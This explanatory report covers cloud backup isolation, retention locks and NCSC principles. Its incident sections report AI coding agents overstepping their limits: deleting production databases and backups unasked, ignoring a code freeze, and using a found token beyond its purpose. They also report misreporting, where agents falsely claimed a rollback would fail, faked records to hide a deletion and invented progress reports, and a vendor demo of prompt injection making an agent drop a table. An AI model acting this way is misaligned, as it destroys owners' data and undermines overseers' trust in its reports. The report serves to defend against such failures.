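# Air-gapped and logically isolated backups in the cloud as protection against destructive software agents and insiders

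## What a cloud backup is and the ways it can be lost

A backup is a separate copy of data from an earlier time, which an organisation keeps so that it can restore the data after a loss. In cloud computing, organisations rent storage and computing power from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud. Many keep their backups with the same provider, often in the same account as the original data. This is cheap and convenient, but one password or key may then be enough to delete the original and every copy. Its holder could be an intruder, an employee with a grudge or, as has happened since 2025, an AI agent that has misread its task.

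Air-gapped and logically isolated backups are meant to keep at least one copy out of reach. An air-gapped or offline backup, such as a tape on a shelf, has no live connection to any network. A logically isolated backup stays online but uses different accounts, permissions and encryption keys from the data it protects. Vendors call this separation a logical air gap.

### Copies that are not quite backups

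*Back Up Business Data*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a backup as a secure copy kept separately from the primary systems. Separation is the most important part of this definition, and several things that people call backups lack it.

A replica is a second live copy that the storage system keeps in step with the first. If a disk or a building fails, the replica takes over almost at once. But the system also copies deletions. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on running large online services, calls replication a "classic but flawed" answer to the question of whether a backup exists, because a bad deletion reaches all the replicas, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* says more mildly that continuous replication may protect less well against corruption and malicious deletion than copies from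 fixed points in time. The milder wording is partly justified because AWS can combine replication with a history of older versions, from which the data can be recovered.

A snapshot records a disk or database at one moment, but whether it counts as a separate copy depends on the product. Google Cloud sells three types. Instant snapshots restore fastest, but they stay in the same zone or region as the disk and are deleted along with it. Standard and archive snapshots are stored elsewhere and remain after the disk is deleted. Nobody can edit the data in a standard or archive snapshot, but a user with the right permission can delete the snapshot, and Google Cloud cannot recover it.

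A feature called a backup can also be lost along with the data it copies. Railway, a smaller cloud host, has a feature called Backups, which takes snapshots of a volume (a virtual disk). According to Railway's *Backups*, wiping the volume deletes all of them. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* states: "Backups protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself." To protect against deletion of the volume, it recommends a dump, an export of the database that the owner can store anywhere. However, its worked example has the reader create the storage for those dumps inside the same project, which is a poor place for a copy meant to survive the project's deletion. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is safer.

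Version history is the set of earlier versions that a storage service keeps when someone overwrites or deletes a file. It is very good for undoing ordinary mistakes, but it is kept in the same store as the current files, usually under the same account, so a person or program with permission to delete old versions can also remove the history.

Archives and backups serve different purposes. Google calls a copy a backup only if an application can load it back in. A firm might accept a week's wait to retrieve seven years of financial records kept for auditors, but the same wait for a customer database could put it out of business.

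### Why one request is enough

Cloud providers split their services into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is the set of interfaces customers use to create, change and delete resources such as databases, disks and storage buckets. The data plane does the everyday work, such as reading and writing files. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives creating a storage bucket as an example of a control plane action, and putting an object into it as an example of a data plane action.

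To use either, a person or program presents a credential, such as a password, key or token. The provider checks that the credential is genuine and that its permissions cover the action. If both checks pass, the action normally goes ahead. The provider has no general way to tell a planned clean-up from a disaster, because the two requests look the same.

A large cloud database can be as easy to delete as a small one. In DynamoDB, an AWS database service, a single request deletes a table and all of its items, according to AWS's *DeleteTable*, and AWS's *Quotas in Amazon DynamoDB* sets no practical limit on table size. The command that removes a ten-row test table could therefore remove a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and the caller would not have to read or move the data. Destroying a petabyte on tape would take physical access to the tapes and a good deal of time.

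Backups have their own deletion commands in the same control plane as the data they copy, so a credential with broad permissions can delete both. Safeguards may also depend on the interface used. A reply in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* explains that deletions from the company's web dashboard had a grace period, while the API call behind one AI agent incident had none.

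Permissions can be much narrower than this. In *Offline backups in an online world* (2019), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), James L advises owners to let backup programs create new copies but not overwrite existing ones, and to give those programs valid credentials only while a backup is running. Malicious software that takes over such a program can then add junk data to the store but cannot erase the existing copies.

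### How much work a backup saves

Two targets describe what an organisation wants from its backups. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that it accepts losing. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest outage it accepts before service returns. *RPO*, from the US standards institute NIST, words the first slightly differently, as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data.

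Suppose a company backs up its database every night at 02:00, and someone deletes the database at 23:00. The newest recovery point, or stored backup, holds the data from 02:00, so the company loses 21 hours of work. This schedule could not have met a recovery point objective (RPO) of four hours, however well the restore went.

AWS's description of backup plans equates backup frequency with the RPO, which is nearly right, but copies take time to make. If a nightly copy starts at 02:00 and needs three hours, a deletion at 04:00 comes before that copy is finished. The company has to restore the previous night's copy and loses 26 hours of data, even though it backs up every 24 hours. According to Google, exporting a database snapshot to the underlying file system may take 40 minutes, a full backup of that file system may take hours, and a restore probably takes about as long as the backup did.

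In *IT Backup* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI advises organisations that need an RPO within 24 hours to favour replication over backup. This is sound advice for a broken disk, but replication is not enough for a deletion because the replica loses the same data. Meeting a short RPO after a deletion requires frequent recovery points, which cloud services can now make. AWS offers hourly copies of its S3 file storage and a continuous backup that can restore S3 data to any moment in the last 35 days.

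The retention period is how long a recovery point stays in the store before it expires. It has to be longer than the time people take to notice damage, or no clean copy (a recovery point from before the damage) will remain. Railway keeps its daily backups for six days, so a customer who uses only the daily schedule and discovers a fault after a week has no clean copy. Such delays are not rare. When Google studied 19 of its own recovery efforts, the hardest cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

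An encryption key is the secret value that turns unreadable stored data back into usable data. Providers commonly encrypt backups to protect them from thieves, but an encrypted backup can't be used without its key. Sometimes the backup and the original share a key. When AWS takes a snapshot of an EBS volume, its standard virtual disk, it encrypts the snapshot with the volume's key, so anyone who destroys that key makes both the disk and its snapshots unreadable. For certain other services, including S3 and DynamoDB, AWS Backup can encrypt the backup with a separate key.

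### The 3-2-1 rule and what it leaves out

The best-known advice on backups is the 3-2-1 rule: keep three copies of anything important, on two kinds of storage, with one of the copies somewhere else. *Data Backup Options* (Ruggiero and Heckathorn, 2012), a paper for the US government's computer emergency team, credits the rule to a 2009 book for photographers by Peter Krogh. The paper counts the original as one of the three copies, so the rule calls for two backups. CISA still recommends it in almost the same words.

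The rule makes good sense for a photographer. Using two kinds of storage protects against a fault that ruins one kind, and keeping a distant copy protects against fire and theft. These problems are usually limited to one type of equipment or one place, so they seldom affect every copy at once.

Storing copies far apart protects them from a fire, but not from someone with permission to delete them all. A company might keep its database in one region (a provider's term for a group of data centres), an export of it in the provider's file storage, and a copy of that export on another continent. This satisfies the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies on two kinds of storage, with one off-site. But if all three copies belong to one account, an administrator can delete them in minutes, and so can anyone who steals the administrator's password.

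James L pointed out part of the problem in a 2019 post: the 3-2-1 rule does not require any copy to be offline. The post therefore puts another rule ahead of it, that at least one backup must be disconnected at any given time. In ANSSI's French version of the 3-2-1 rule, the "1" stands for one offline copy instead of the one off-site copy in the American version.

Australia's government has gone at the question of deletion directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* grades organisations on three levels, and each level takes the power to alter or delete backups away from more people:

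- At Level One, ordinary user accounts cannot modify or delete backups.
- At Level Two, privileged accounts cannot either, unless they belong to backup administrators.
- At Level Three, even backup administrators cannot do so until the retention period ends.

Only Level Three addresses the theft or misuse of a backup administrator's credential. In the cloud, it generally requires a retention lock, a rule in the storage system that prevents deletion before a set date.

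### Five ways to lose a backup

Deletion is the most obvious danger to a backup, but there are others. The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, published in November 2024, gives the fullest short list of them. Ransomware is malicious software that makes an organisation's data unreadable so that criminals can demand payment. The criminals also attack backups, because victims who can restore their data have less reason to pay. Each of the five principles addresses a threat. The NCSC wrote them with criminals in mind, but most of the threats can also happen by accident, so the list is a fair test for any backup design. It covers data loss but not data theft.

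Principle 1 concerns the destruction of backups by deleting, editing or overwriting them. The NCSC suggests that a service could block all changes to a backup once it is created, for a period the owner sets in advance. It could also hide deleted data for a while before erasing it, or delay the deletion and raise an alarm. The most drastic option is to reject destructive requests from every customer account and handle exceptions through a separate channel agreed beforehand. This would apply to human administrators and to machine identities such as backup agents and security scanners.

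An attacker may not need to delete the backups if they can lock the customer out. Principle 2 addresses this threat, in which the attacker disables or deletes every account that the customer could use to reach the backups, or closes the customer's whole account. A retention lock would not by itself solve this, because the customer still could not reach the copies. The NCSC's remedy is a way in that does not depend on the customer's own systems, such as a spare account or device, or a passphrase on paper that the customer reads to the provider over the phone.

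Principle 3 addresses flooding. If a store keeps only the latest 30 backups, an attacker can scramble the live data and then trigger 30 backups in an afternoon, which pushes out every clean copy without a deletion request. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number. Under a 30-day rule, new backups can't push out clean copies early, but the clean copies are still lost if the damage goes unnoticed for more than 30 days. Copies can also be damaged without an attacker. Ruggiero and Heckathorn warned in 2012 that rolling backups, which keep updating the backup files from the originals, can silently spread corruption into them.

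The NCSC's Principle 4 covers encryption keys. If someone deletes or changes the key to an encrypted backup, the backup still exists but nobody can read it. The usual protections on the backup don't prevent this, because the key is a separate resource with its own permissions. One of the NCSC's suggestions is to print the master key as text or a QR code and keep it in a safe.

Principle 5 is meant to counter tampering that nobody notices. An intruder who shortens the retention period or stops the nightly backup job destroys nothing that day, and the damage appears only when someone needs to restore. The NCSC wants alerts for such changes, for mass deletion requests, and for edits to encryption policies or administrator accounts, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The alerts must also use a channel that still works when the customer's own systems are down. Some of the defences under Principle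 1 depend on these alerts. For example, if an attacker deletes every backup from a service that holds deleted data for 14 days, the owner has 14 days to notice before the copies are permanently lost.

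## Who deletes data: software agents, insiders and intruders

A deletion request looks the same to the provider whoever sends it, but who might send one matters to the data's owner, because protection that is good enough against a program's mistakes can be useless against a determined thief. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, often without a person approving each one. When an agent deletes data by mistake, it also deletes the backups only if the same command happens to reach them. An angry employee may know exactly where the backups are, and a criminal who wants a ransom has a reason to look for them.

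| | AI agent making a mistake | Insider | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The permissions its user granted, plus any credential it can find | A work account or key, which may still work after the job ends | Stolen credentials, or access that the victim gave to another company's software |
| Intent | No intent to harm | Often revenge, sometimes unknown | Usually money |
| Speed | Seconds or minutes | Hours by hand, much less with a script | Slower to get in, fast once inside |
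| Patience | None | Minutes to months after leaving | Can wait for clean copies to expire |
| Backups | Deletes them only if the command reaches them | May know where they are | Looks for them |

Some cases fit more than one column. An employee who types the wrong command is much like a software agent, but does the damage more slowly. An intruder who takes control of an agent gains its permissions and uses them with criminal intent.

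### PocketOS: one token and a disputed loss

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

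The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked to, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It used an API token (a credential for programs) that it found in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway's API required no confirmation, so a single request deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production data, in nine seconds.

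Crane reported that the backups were deleted along with the volume and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. The company restored that copy. On the Saturday, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

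In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote that the company had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. The old API route had also deleted the records that pointed to the backups, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site for every customer, including those who never set up their own. The company confirmed the recovery by email to Live Science, which covered the case in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

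The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crane wrote while the data was still missing and Abdelwahab wrote after Railway had found it. Crane was right that PocketOS had no usable recent copy that weekend, but on Railway's evidence the loss was not permanent. Abdelwahab does not say whether Railway restored the customer's own backups or the offsite disaster copy. If it restored the customer's backups, Railway's documentation overstated the loss by warning that wiping a volume deletes them all. If it restored the disaster copy, the documentation was right, and PocketOS recovered from a copy it could neither see nor restore itself. In both cases PocketOS had to wait for Railway, which for more than 30 hours could not tell Crane whether a recovery was possible, and a company in that position can't promise its own customers a recovery time.

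They also disagree about the token. Crane complains that Railway tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers account, workspace and project tokens, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS had used an account token, the broadest kind. Crane is wrong about environments, and a project token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But none of these tokens is limited to one operation, such as changing domains, which was all PocketOS wanted. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

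Much of the press coverage concerned the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science cautions that a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. It is plausible that the agent made this guess, but the confession is weak evidence that it did. For backups, it matters more that PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's settings and that these rules did not stop the request. Such rules are text input to the model. The provider never checks them and refuses a request only if permissions disallow it.

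### DataTalks.Club: the right permissions and the wrong list

The second case occurred in February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, which runs standalone courses on a web platform. The platform's database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, was using Terraform, a program that builds cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists what it has built in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

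Grigorev published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the alexeyondata newsletter. The events of 26 February ran as follows:

1. At about 10 pm he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use Terraform to deploy changes to another website. He had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing system and started to build it again.
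2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run. Some duplicates already existed, so he told the agent to find and delete those, leaving production alone.
3. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev did not notice.
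4. The agent then reported that it could not finish the clean-up with AWS's command-line tool and would run "terraform destroy" instead. This seemed sensible to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it go ahead.
5. By about 11 pm the command had deleted the production database, the network, the servers and the load balancers.

AWS had been taking a snapshot of the database every night at 2 am. Grigorev looked for the latest one and found none. The event log showed that AWS had created it, but the entry did not lead to a snapshot. AWS support later explained that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database.

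The data survived because AWS still had a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's account. He had paid for a faster support plan around midnight, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and support staff found the snapshot within the hour. Restoring it required a long phone call and a referral to an internal team. The database was back after 24 hours in total, with 1,943,200 rows in its table of course answers.

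Grigorev blames himself for the incident, and the timeline largely supports this. Claude had advised him to keep the two websites in separate setups, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also had several chances to read the plan before the command ran. However, carelessness does not fully explain the incident. The agent's job was to delete cloud resources, its permissions suited that job, and each request was valid. The error was in the list of what to delete, which permission checks do not cover.

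He has since made backups that Terraform does not manage, added a daily restore test, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. The first change most directly addresses what went wrong, because when one tool manages both the database and its snapshots, a mistake in that tool's list of resources can delete both.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered because their providers still held data that deletions made with the customers' credentials had not erased. Neither customer had planned for this. An isolated backup provides the same protection by design, and the owner knows beforehand that the copy exists.

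### Other accidents, and one that AI did not cause

Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, had a similar experience in July 2025 while trying out the AI agent on the coding platform Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent made changes anyway, so the freeze can't have been much more than an instruction. The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between test and production databases, which is a stronger safeguard than an instruction.

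*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair problems. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties before it starts, but the agent gave it the address of the production database. The command reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared entirely because the outdated files it used to rebuild the structure did not include them.

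The developer lost users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other sources, and the developer had to rebuild the rest. The stakes were low, but the way the data was lost is worrying because the command's name contains the word "diff", which suggests a harmless comparison. A safeguard that requires approval for commands containing words like "delete" or "drop" would have let it through.

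Similar reports appeared through the autumn. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Claude Code in September, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a year of lecture notes lost in November. These cases concern people's own files, but an agent can also delete cloud data too quickly for anyone to step in partway.

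In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the newspaper's sources were unnamed. They said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The claim was disputed from the first day, and Euronews framed it as a question in *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026).

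The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found no AI involvement. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error and that its programme director said a backup had failed. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the same explanation. TV4 is not a neutral party, but an investigation and a named director are better evidence than anonymous sources. The incident was an ordinary backup failure that became world news because AI was blamed for it. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November into 2027.

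### What the incident counts cannot show

The false television story could easily end up in a database of AI incidents, since such databases rely heavily on press reports. The largest count of agent accidents so far comes from Cyera, a data security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and discussion threads. They sorted the reports with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases that mattered to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. They list 65 incidents of deletion or code destruction.

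These numbers show that agents have deleted business data many times, but estimating how likely this is to happen to a company would require a denominator, such as the number of agents in use, the tasks they carried out or the hours they worked with permission to delete. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Suppose agents carried out a million tasks in one month and caused three incidents, and a year later they carried out 50 million tasks a month and caused 30. The count would have risen tenfold while the risk per task fell by four-fifths. If use had grown less than tenfold, the same rise in incidents would have meant a higher risk per task. Cyera's figures are consistent with either a falling or a rising risk.

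They also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people. That would require counting how often human engineers delete the wrong database while doing the same work, and such human mistakes rarely make the news.

The counting also has problems. Halamish and Tokarev sort their incidents into three main categories of 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344, and they do not explain the difference. They report that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, which contradicts Railway's statement. They also attribute outages at AWS to AI tools. Amazon blames "user error" for a December outage that followed changes by its Kiro coding tool, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Whether that counts as an AI incident depends on how much of the blame lies with the tool and how much with the engineers who let it make changes.

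Halamish and Tokarev think that companies hide many cases of data loss, and they are very likely right, because a company that restores its database in an hour has little reason to tell anyone. Public cases therefore probably overstate how often backups fail. Cyera also has a commercial interest here, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) introduces its product for controlling agents. The research is still worth considering, but its claims need to be checked one by one.

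*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security firm Token Security, asked companies about their AI agents. According to Claw Times, 65% of the organisations surveyed had at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the previous 12 months. The most common consequence was data exposure, at 61%, followed by operational disruption, at 43%. The 65% can't be read as the share of companies that lost data, because "incident" also covers cases such as an agent showing a salary file to the wrong colleague, which a backup can't prevent or undo.

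To plan backups, a database owner mostly needs to know that one mistaken command can delete the backups along with the data, and two well-documented cases are enough to establish that. The missing rate matters less, though an insurer would need it to set a price.

### Insiders

Employees and contractors deliberately destroyed company systems well before AI agents existed. The evidence for these cases is better than for those involving agents, because prosecutors have to prove what happened.

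The brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company in Washington, D.C. that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. On 18 February 2025 the company fired both in an online meeting, after learning that Sohaib had a felony conviction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, evidence at Sohaib's trial showed that the brothers acted immediately after the meeting and over several hours deleted about 96 databases of government information, including case files and software for handling freedom of information requests. The jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges.

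The earlier indictment, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, alleges that the brothers first issued commands that stopped anyone else from modifying the databases. It also alleges that about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, by contrast, reported what they had done as soon as someone asked. Owners usually discover a mistake quickly, but an insider may try to delay discovery, and if backups expire after a few days, the delay can leave the owner without a usable copy.

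Cutting off the brothers' access before the meeting would have prevented the damage. Because deleting the 96 databases took several hours, an administrator who noticed after half an hour might still have saved most of the data.

Sudhish Ramesh waited much longer. He left the network equipment maker Cisco in April 2018, having worked on systems that ran its Webex Teams service on AWS. Five months later his AWS key still worked, and he used it to get back in, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco's Network* dates the intrusion to 24 September. SecureWorld, citing the plea, reported that Ramesh ran code from his own Google Cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines, which are rented computers that exist only as software on the provider's hardware.

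More than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts went down, some for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time and refunded over $1 million to customers, according to SecurityWeek, although there was no sign that customer data had leaked. A judge sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison and a $15,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*. The authorities gave no motive at the time of the plea. With a script, one person could delete hundreds of machines without hours of manual work, so speed does not clearly separate software agents from insiders.

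In a similar third case, the cloud engineer Miklos Brody damaged his former employer's network after the company fired him. In 2023 a court in San Francisco sentenced him to two years in prison for the network intrusion and for lying to a government agency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Disgruntled Cloud Engineer Sentenced to Two Years in Prison*, 2023).

All four people acted after their jobs had ended, but current employees can also be a threat. Former employees are easier to prosecute because they no longer had any right to log in. An administrator who is still employed can delete a backup during normal work and call it a mistake, and such a case may never reach a court. Revoking access on the last day is easy and would probably have stopped Ramesh, but it does not stop an administrator who prepares the damage while still employed, for example by shortening the retention period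 a month before resigning.

### Intruders

An intruder starts with no permissions and has to acquire them, but ends up with the same ones as the victim's own staff. Unlike the Akhters and Ramesh, ransomware criminals want the backups gone so that the victim will pay. One such group, Storm-0501, targeted a victim's cloud backups in 2025. An intruder can also wait before deleting anything, and during a month inside an account can learn when backups run, who receives the alerts and how soon old copies expire.

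Intruders can also gain access through the AI tools that employees connect to company systems, because anyone who breaks into such a tool can use its connection. *AI Agents*, by the security vendor Kiteworks, describes a breach that the web hosting company Vercel disclosed in April 2026. The attackers first compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool, and then used the access a Vercel employee had granted it to enter Vercel's internal systems. A company can miss this route even if it reviews its own staff's permissions carefully, because the weak point is at another company.

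An intruder may not need to break in if an agent will follow instructions in text that the intruder has written. In a demonstration by the security firm Eve Security, an agent assigned to close a ticket, an entry in a list of software tasks, also dropped a production table, deleting it and its contents. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* presents this as an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. The demonstration was a vendor's test, not an attack on a real company, but it suggests that planted instructions can lead an agent without bad intentions to seek out backups and delete them for a criminal.

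Intruders now use agents too. Vakulov (2026), in *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?*, describes agents that exploit software flaws sooner after their discovery, steal credentials and extend an attack with little human help. People therefore have less time to notice an intruder and lock the account, but a backup that the intruder cannot delete does not depend on their reacting quickly.

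### Why permissions alone are not enough

If every one of these deletions needed a valid credential, handing out fewer powerful credentials would help, but arguably it will never be enough. An agent, an insider or an intruder can use any credential within reach, and no organisation knows all of those credentials or everything that each one allows. Sooner or later, therefore, a destructive request will succeed.

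The argument depends mostly on its second step, which the cases support. PocketOS knew that its token existed but thought it worked only for domains. Someone who had left Cisco still had a working key. Vercel was exposed through a tool that another company operated. These are three different gaps in knowledge, and a company would have to close all of them to know how exposed it is.

A good clean-up of forgotten credentials postpones the problem but does not remove it, because the remaining risk accumulates over time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 100 forgotten credentials that can delete important data, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a bad deletion. The probability of at least one such deletion within a year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the company finds and removes 90 of them, the probability falls to about 10% a year, but over ten years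 it is again about 63%.

The best objection comes from the principle of least privilege, which holds that each person and program should have only the permissions their work requires. On this view, the cases above are examples of bad practice and don't prove that permissions themselves are inadequate. A token limited to staging would have protected PocketOS, read-only access would have saved the website that Opus 5 reset, and Ramesh could not have used his key if Cisco had revoked it. Least privilege also has an advantage over backups, because a refused request causes no outage, while a company that relies on its backups may be offline for a day.

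All of this is true, and a company with an account-wide token in a text file should fix that before buying anything. But least privilege depends on the owner knowing who has which permissions, and the argument is that owners lack this knowledge. PocketOS would have said it followed the principle, since it had created a token for one narrow purpose.

Some work also requires the power to delete. Terraform must be able to remove resources to do its job, and at DataTalks.Club the agent's task was to delete duplicate resources. Stricter permissions could have helped there only by separating the duplicates from the production system, for instance with separate accounts, which Grigorev now says he is considering for another project. Somebody would still administer the production account and could run the wrong command in it. Least privilege can reduce the number of people and programs able to delete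 data, but seldom to zero.

Surviving a bad deletion is easier than preventing every one, because it requires only one copy that the credential used cannot reach, whereas prevention requires a company to manage every credential correctly. However, the backup account also has an administrator, whose credentials can be leaked or misused like any others. If a separate account is only another set of permissions, it lowers the odds of losing the backup but doesn't provide a different kind of protection. This reasoning supports keeping a copy that no everyday credential can delete, whether because the storage system blocks deletion, a second person has to approve it, or the copy is stored offline.

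### Has an agent destroyed data on purpose?

In all the agent incidents described here, the deletion looks like a mistake. The agents mistook production for a test system or an old list for the current one, and deleted data as a step in an assigned task. A malicious employee with the same access would have looked for further copies to destroy, but neither the agent at PocketOS nor the one at DataTalks.Club did.

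Some evidence suggests that agents have tried to conceal damage or failures, though it does not show that an agent wanted to destroy data. According to Cyera, the agent that deleted a live database against instructions in July 2025 then tried to generate fake records to hide the deletion. The Replit agent also made a false statement about the rollback, but Lemkin was unsure whether it had made the answer up or simply lacked information about the recovery options. Halamish and Tokarev cite a report of an agent that invented progress reports to cover up failures in a long task. If agents do this often, owners will find out about damage later and will need to keep backups for longer.

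The lack of known cases of deliberate deletion by an agent is less reassuring than it seems. Halamish and Tokarev define agent-inflicted damage as harm that AI systems cause unintentionally, so their definition would exclude such a case. A deliberate deletion would also be hard to recognise, because the log would contain a valid request, as it does after a mistake, and the agent's own explanation would be no better evidence than the PocketOS "confession".

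There is good evidence that agents destroy data by accident, and a vendor has demonstrated that outsiders can direct an agent to do it. None of these cases is a confirmed example of an agent destroying data for its own purposes. A confirmation prompt or a hidden old version will prevent or undo most mistakes, but an agent that meant to destroy the data could confirm the prompt and delete the old version too. A copy that is safe from a hostile administrator is equally safe from an agent using that administrator's credentials, so owners can act without first settling how likely deliberate destruction by an agent is.

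## Immutable backups: what a retention lock prevents

A retention lock can protect a backup even from a hostile administrator, because until a set date the storage system rejects every request to delete or change it, including requests from the account owner. Engineers call a backup locked this way immutable and this type of storage WORM, short for "write once, read many".

A retention lock blocks deletion of a backup until a set date, no matter who sends the request. An intruder who steals an administrator's identity may pass a permission check but still can't delete the backup before that date.

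Several common protections look similar but are weaker:

- Read-only permission stops a user from deleting data, but an administrator can change the permission or use another account.
- Deletion protection is a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. Azure's version, the resource lock, blocks even an owner's delete request, but the owner can remove the lock and try again.
- Versioning keeps old versions of a file, but a user with enough permission can delete those too.

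All of these are useful against accidents. A feature is a true retention lock only if the person who wants to delete the data cannot remove the protection first. Some features that providers describe as immutable storage allow such removal in one of their modes, so whether they are true retention locks depends on their settings.

### The locks on the three large clouds

AWS's S3 file storage has a feature called Object Lock. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, each lock covers one version of one file until a "retain until" date. The owner can set the date for each file or give the bucket a default period, which S3 counts from the moment each file arrives. Anyone with permission to set locks can extend one, but shortening or removing it depends on the mode:

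- In governance mode, users with a special bypass permission can shorten the lock, remove it or delete the file. Their request must also carry a header, an extra line of information, that asks for the bypass.
- In compliance mode, no user can do any of this, including the root user, the most powerful login in an account. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole AWS account.

If a backup program sends its own lock settings with a file, those settings replace the bucket's default, so a program set to one day locks the file for only one day even if the default is 30. To prevent locks that are accidentally too short, the owner can set a minimum retention period in the bucket policy. S3 also offers a legal hold, which has no end date, but any user with permission to manage legal holds can remove it, so it does not protect against administrators.

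AWS now offers variable retention too, for owners who don't know in advance how long they will need a file. The file stays locked while a hold is on, and releasing the hold starts a countdown of, say, 30 days. If the file is in compliance mode, an intruder who releases the hold still has to wait 30 days to delete it. Shortening the countdown doesn't help, because S3 never moves the file's unlock date earlier.

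AWS Backup, which makes and stores backups of other AWS services, has a separate feature called Vault Lock. It locks all the recovery points in a vault, the container that holds them. In governance mode, users with the right permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, they can change or remove it only during a cooling-off period, after which neither the customer nor AWS can. The owner can set this period to anything from 72 hours to 36,500 days (about 100 years), and until it ends, a hostile administrator with the right permissions can still remove the lock.

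The same AWS command creates a Vault Lock in either mode. It creates a compliance lock if the engineer specifies the length of the cooling-off period and a governance lock otherwise, so forgetting that parameter results in the weaker mode. The lock can also set a minimum retention period for new backups, but recovery points already in the vault keep their old expiry dates. For example, existing backups with seven-day retention can still expire on schedule after a vault is locked with a 30-day minimum.

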